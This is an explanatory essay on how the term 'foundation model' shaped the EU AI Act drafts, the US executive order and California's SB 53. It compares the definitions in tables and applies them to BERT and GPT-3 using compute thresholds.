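The evidence of the name's influence is firmer in law than in research, because drafts of laws are dated. The EU spent three years negotiating its AI Act, and "foundation model" appeared in the negotiating texts for only about six months.

### The law before the word

The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, four months before Stanford announced its term. The proposal sorted AI systems by the risks of their intended use, so a system for screening job applicants faced strict duties and a spam filter did not. It had no category for a model that could do both jobs. According to Bruegel's *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence*, the scheme followed product liability law, which assumes a product has a single, well-defined purpose.

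Uuk (2026), head of European policy at the Future of Life Institute, recalls in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* that the institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, pointed out the gap during the Commission's public consultation. The consultation closed on 6 August 2021, twelve days before Stanford announced its centre.

That November, the Slovenian presidency of the Council, where the governments of the member states negotiate, drafted an Article 52a on "general purpose AI". The draft mostly exempted such systems. Kohn and van Neerven (2023) explain in *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* that duties would arise only when someone sold or used a system for an application that the Act already covered. The French and Czech presidencies then proposed duties for general-purpose systems that might end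 up in high-risk uses. The Council settled its position on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so ChatGPT and Stanford's term had little influence on the Council's category.

The Council defined "general-purpose AI" loosely, by functions that the provider intended, such as translation or answering questions. *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* (2023) warned that the wording might even cover linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. The term could also mislead. A forum post, *How do they define general purpose AI systems?*, said that regulation of "general AI" was being considered, and *The Opaque Law of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) calls the category artificial general intelligence, which usually means a hypothetical machine that matches people at almost everything. Critics had objected that "foundation" was an overstatement,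 but "general-purpose" evidently carries the same risk.

### Parliament's draft and Stanford's scorecard

The European Parliament added "foundation model" to the text in the position it adopted on 14 June 2023. Article 3(1c) defined the term, and Article 28b set out the duties of providers. Inside Privacy (2023) lists the duties in the version that two committees had agreed in May. Providers would have to reduce foreseeable risks, examine their data for bias, write instructions for companies that build on the model, and register the model in an EU database. Providers of models used in generative AI would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data.

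These duties applied before anyone had built the model into a product. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, link this to Parliament's wish to cover the whole chain of companies behind an AI product. For instance, a bias in how the model handles language is easier to tackle at the start than separately in every application.

The day after the vote, the people who had coined the term published a scorecard, *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023). They found 22 requirements for foundation model providers in Parliament's draft and chose the 12 they could assess from public information. They graded ten providers from 0 to 4 on each, for a maximum total of 48. The two lead authors scored every provider separately and agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.74 (1 is perfect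 agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The whole team then settled the differences.

No provider came close to full marks. Tech Brew (2023) reported 36 points for the open model BLOOM, 27 for Google's PaLM 2, 25 for GPT-4 and 21 for Meta's LLaMA. Anthropic, AI21 Labs and the German company Aleph Alpha each scored below a quarter of the maximum. The draft required providers to explain which risks they had failed to reduce and why, but none did. The Stanford group acknowledged that its grades were not a proper legal interpretation and that the ten requirements it left out included some of the most demanding.

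The study nevertheless concluded that compliance was feasible, because taking the better of OpenAI's and BLOOM's grades on each requirement gives 42 points. This argument is generous, since the study also found that open releases did well on disclosing data and computation while closed ones did better on deployment. A single company may struggle to do well on both.

The Stanford group later advised legislators, and in December 2023 it proposed sorting models into two tiers by their impact on the market. The final Act also has two tiers, but negotiators had already been close to agreeing on tiers in October. They chose training computation as the main criterion, and the Act does not give independent researchers the access that the group wanted.

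### How the word left the Act

On 9 November 2023, Germany, France and Italy turned against binding rules for foundation models. Kohn and van Neerven attribute this to pressure from national AI companies, particularly Aleph Alpha and the French start-up Mistral, which feared falling further behind American and Chinese competitors. Parliament's representatives reportedly ended that day's meeting two hours early. According to Table.Media's *AI Act dispute over foundation models and GPAI before the trilogue*, France wanted "regulated self-regulation", and Germany and Italy supported it in an unofficial position paper.

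Ten days later the Commission offered a compromise with weaker duties and replaced "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model". The three governments had objected to the rules, and the new term covered much the same models as the old one, so the change of name was probably not a concession, despite its timing.

The official reason was that the law should outlast current technology. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a negotiating note of 28 November, calls the new approach "technology-neutral". In December a Commission official told journalists that "we were looking for a more general term" because there might be different technical approaches in future, according to Techzine's *EU lets AI developers determine whether to comply with strictest AI Act*.

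This explanation is only partly convincing. "Foundation" describes a role, which a model built by some future method could also fill. Parliament's definition mentioned no training technique beyond the use of data at scale, while the supposedly neutral definition that replaced it mentions self-supervision, though only as an example. A simpler explanation is that the Council and Parliament had to merge their texts. The Council had written about general-purpose systems and Parliament about foundation models, and "general-purpose AI model" combines the Council's adjective with Parliament's noun.

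### Whose words are in the definition

The final definition is in Article 3(63) of the Act, which has been in force since August 2024. Its main phrases can be compared with the two earlier definitions.

| | Stanford, 2021 | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | "broad data" | "broad data at scale" | "a large amount of data", as an example |
| Method | "generally using self-supervision at scale" | none named | "self-supervision at scale", as an example |
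| Generality | no separate condition | "designed for generality of output" | "displays significant generality" |
| Tasks | adaptable to "a wide range of downstream tasks" | adaptable to "a wide range of distinctive tasks" | "competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks" |
| Later use | part of the condition on tasks | no separate condition | fit for "a variety of downstream systems or applications" |

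Parliament's definition kept broad data, adaptation and a wide range of tasks from Stanford's, and added generality of output. The final Act brought back self-supervision, which Parliament had left out. The Act's clause that models count "regardless of the way" they reach the market closely resembles part of the Council's 2022 definition of a general-purpose system.

An intermediate draft links the old name to the new one even more closely, showing that the negotiators relabelled a definition they were already using. In autumn 2023 the Council still defined a "foundation model" as "capable to competently perform a wide range of distinctive tasks". The note of 28 November applies the same words to a "general-purpose AI model".

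Bommasani, Hau and colleagues conclude in *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* (2024) that Parliament's definition, their own proposal and the final Act all closely match Stanford's original 2021 definition. They were judging the influence of their own work, but the wording mostly supports their conclusion. The important exception is that the Stanford and Parliament definitions cover models that can be adapted to many tasks, while the Act's definition covers models that can perform many tasks competently. Stanford had rejected the name "general-purpose model" in 2021 because it hid the need for adaptation, but the Act adopted that name and dropped adaptation from the definition.

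After comparing the drafts that preceded the final agreement, Fernandez Llorca, Gomez and colleagues (2024) had recommended defining "foundation model" by general-purpose capabilities, which standardised tests would measure. One of them, Gabriele Mazzini, had led the drafting of the Commission's proposal. The final definition rests on capabilities but does not specify any tests.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the first major revision of the Act, does not change the definition of "general-purpose AI model", though it changes the definition of a safety component and adds two definitions of smaller companies. It came into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models, with fines of up to 3%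 of a company's worldwide turnover.

### The United States and Britain

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used Stanford's term in defining a "dual-use foundation model". Such a model was trained on broad data, generally used self-supervision, had at least tens of billions of parameters and was applicable in a wide range of contexts. It also had to perform well, or be easily modified to perform well, at tasks that posed a serious risk to security, such as helping people make biological weapons. The conditions on broad data and self-supervision are almost word for word Stanford's. Until officials set more detailed criteria, the order's reporting duties applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the data was mainly biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

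California then put the term into a law that is still in force. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, making California the first state to regulate developers of frontier models directly, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. It defines a foundation model as one trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. These three conditions are the European Parliament's, nearly verbatim. The definition started at Stanford, and California apparently took it from the Parliament's version, which the EU had dropped from its text.

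The British government renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce in September 2023, five months after announcing it. The philosopher Gina Helfrich argued in *The harms of terminology* (2024) that "frontier AI" has colonial associations and feeds hype.

"Frontier", unlike "foundation", refers to the most capable models at a given time, regardless of what anyone builds on them. SB 53 uses "foundation" to describe a kind of model and "frontier" to select the largest models of that kind.

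### BERT and GPT-3 under each definition

Two of Stanford's original examples show how much the definitions differ in practice. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations for each parameter and each token, meaning a word or piece of a word, that the model processes in training. For GPT-3, with its 175 billion parameters and about 300 billion training tokens, that gives:

6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3 × 10²³ FLOP

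OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 estimates that training the larger version of BERT, which has about 340 million parameters, took about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly a six-hundredth of the figure for GPT-3.

In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission treats training with more than 10²³ FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose, provided the model can generate language, or images or video from text. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is capable enough to pose systemic risk, and gives its provider extra duties, such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents.

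| Test | BERT | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford's definition | In | In |
| Parliament's definition | Probably in | In |
| Final Act's definition | Probably out | In |
| Commission's guidelines (10²³) | Out | In |
| Act's systemic-risk presumption (10²⁵) | Out | Out |
| US "dual-use foundation model" | Out: too small | Large enough, but dangerous ability doubtful |
| SB 53 "foundation model" | Probably in | In |
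| SB 53 "frontier model" (10²⁶) | Out | Out |

These results are about definitions. Whether Google or OpenAI would have legal duties also depends on matters such as when the company put the model on the market and under what licence.

BERT is the clearest example of a difference between foundation models and the Act's category of general-purpose AI models. *The Opaque Law of Artificial Intelligence* counts BERT as a foundation model under Parliament's draft, which is reasonable if "generality of output" covers what BERT can do after fine-tuning. Without fine-tuning, it mostly fills in missing words, so it hardly performs a wide range of tasks competently. The Act's preamble also suggests that BERT falls outside the Act's category. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) cites a passage under which models with at least a billion parameters, trained by self-supervision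 on a large amount of data, should count as general. BERT has about a third of that number, though the passage does not strictly exclude smaller models. Tech Policy Press' *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act* nevertheless equates the Act's category with foundation models and names BERT as an example.

GPT-3's training compute was three times the Commission's threshold and about a thirtieth of the Act's higher one, 10²⁵ operations. In August 2024 the Stanford group, using estimates from the research organisation Epoch, counted eight models from seven developers above the higher threshold. Negotiators had quickly lowered this systemic-risk threshold, from 10²⁶ in the note of 28 November 2023 to 10²⁵ in the final Act.

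Under SB 53, the words "foundation model" would matter only for a specialised system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, such as a very large weather model. Almost every other model above that threshold would meet the definition anyway, so the threshold largely determines which models are covered.

### Whether the law needed the word

The argument that the name mattered starts with a gap in the Commission's proposal. To regulate GPT-4 itself, legislators had to describe a model that existed before anyone had decided what to use it for. The Council's category did not do this, because it covered systems and depended on their intended functions. Stanford had offered a short definition that separated the model from its applications, and Parliament attached its duties to the model. The final Act keeps that separation by defining general-purpose models and the systems built on them separately.

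But the Future of Life Institute had noticed the gap before the term existed, and the Council had begun to fill it before ChatGPT appeared. ChatGPT then made the problem urgent. Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries* describes policymakers who suddenly had to fit a technology with many shifting purposes into a framework for narrow uses. Uuk thinks ChatGPT made an existing problem "politically impossible to ignore". He has a stake in this account, since his institute gave the early warning and he worked on the provisions, but the dates support it.

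The closest thing to a test came in November 2023, when negotiators removed the term "foundation model" but kept a definition of the same kind of model, with duties for its provider. Some duties became weaker, but three large governments had been demanding that for their own reasons. California offers a second comparison. In 2024, its legislature passed an earlier bill, SB 1047, which used the neutral term "covered model" with the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and a minimum training cost. Newsom vetoed the bill, but its definition singled out the largest models without calling them foundation models.

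By November 2023, the term "foundation model" might already have given Parliament's drafters the idea of regulating a model separately from its uses. They could probably have reached that idea without Stanford, since Uuk says the French presidency had proposed separate treatment for general-purpose models in 2022. The borrowed phrases are good evidence that Stanford influenced how legislators described these models, but there is much weaker evidence that it changed what they required of the companies.
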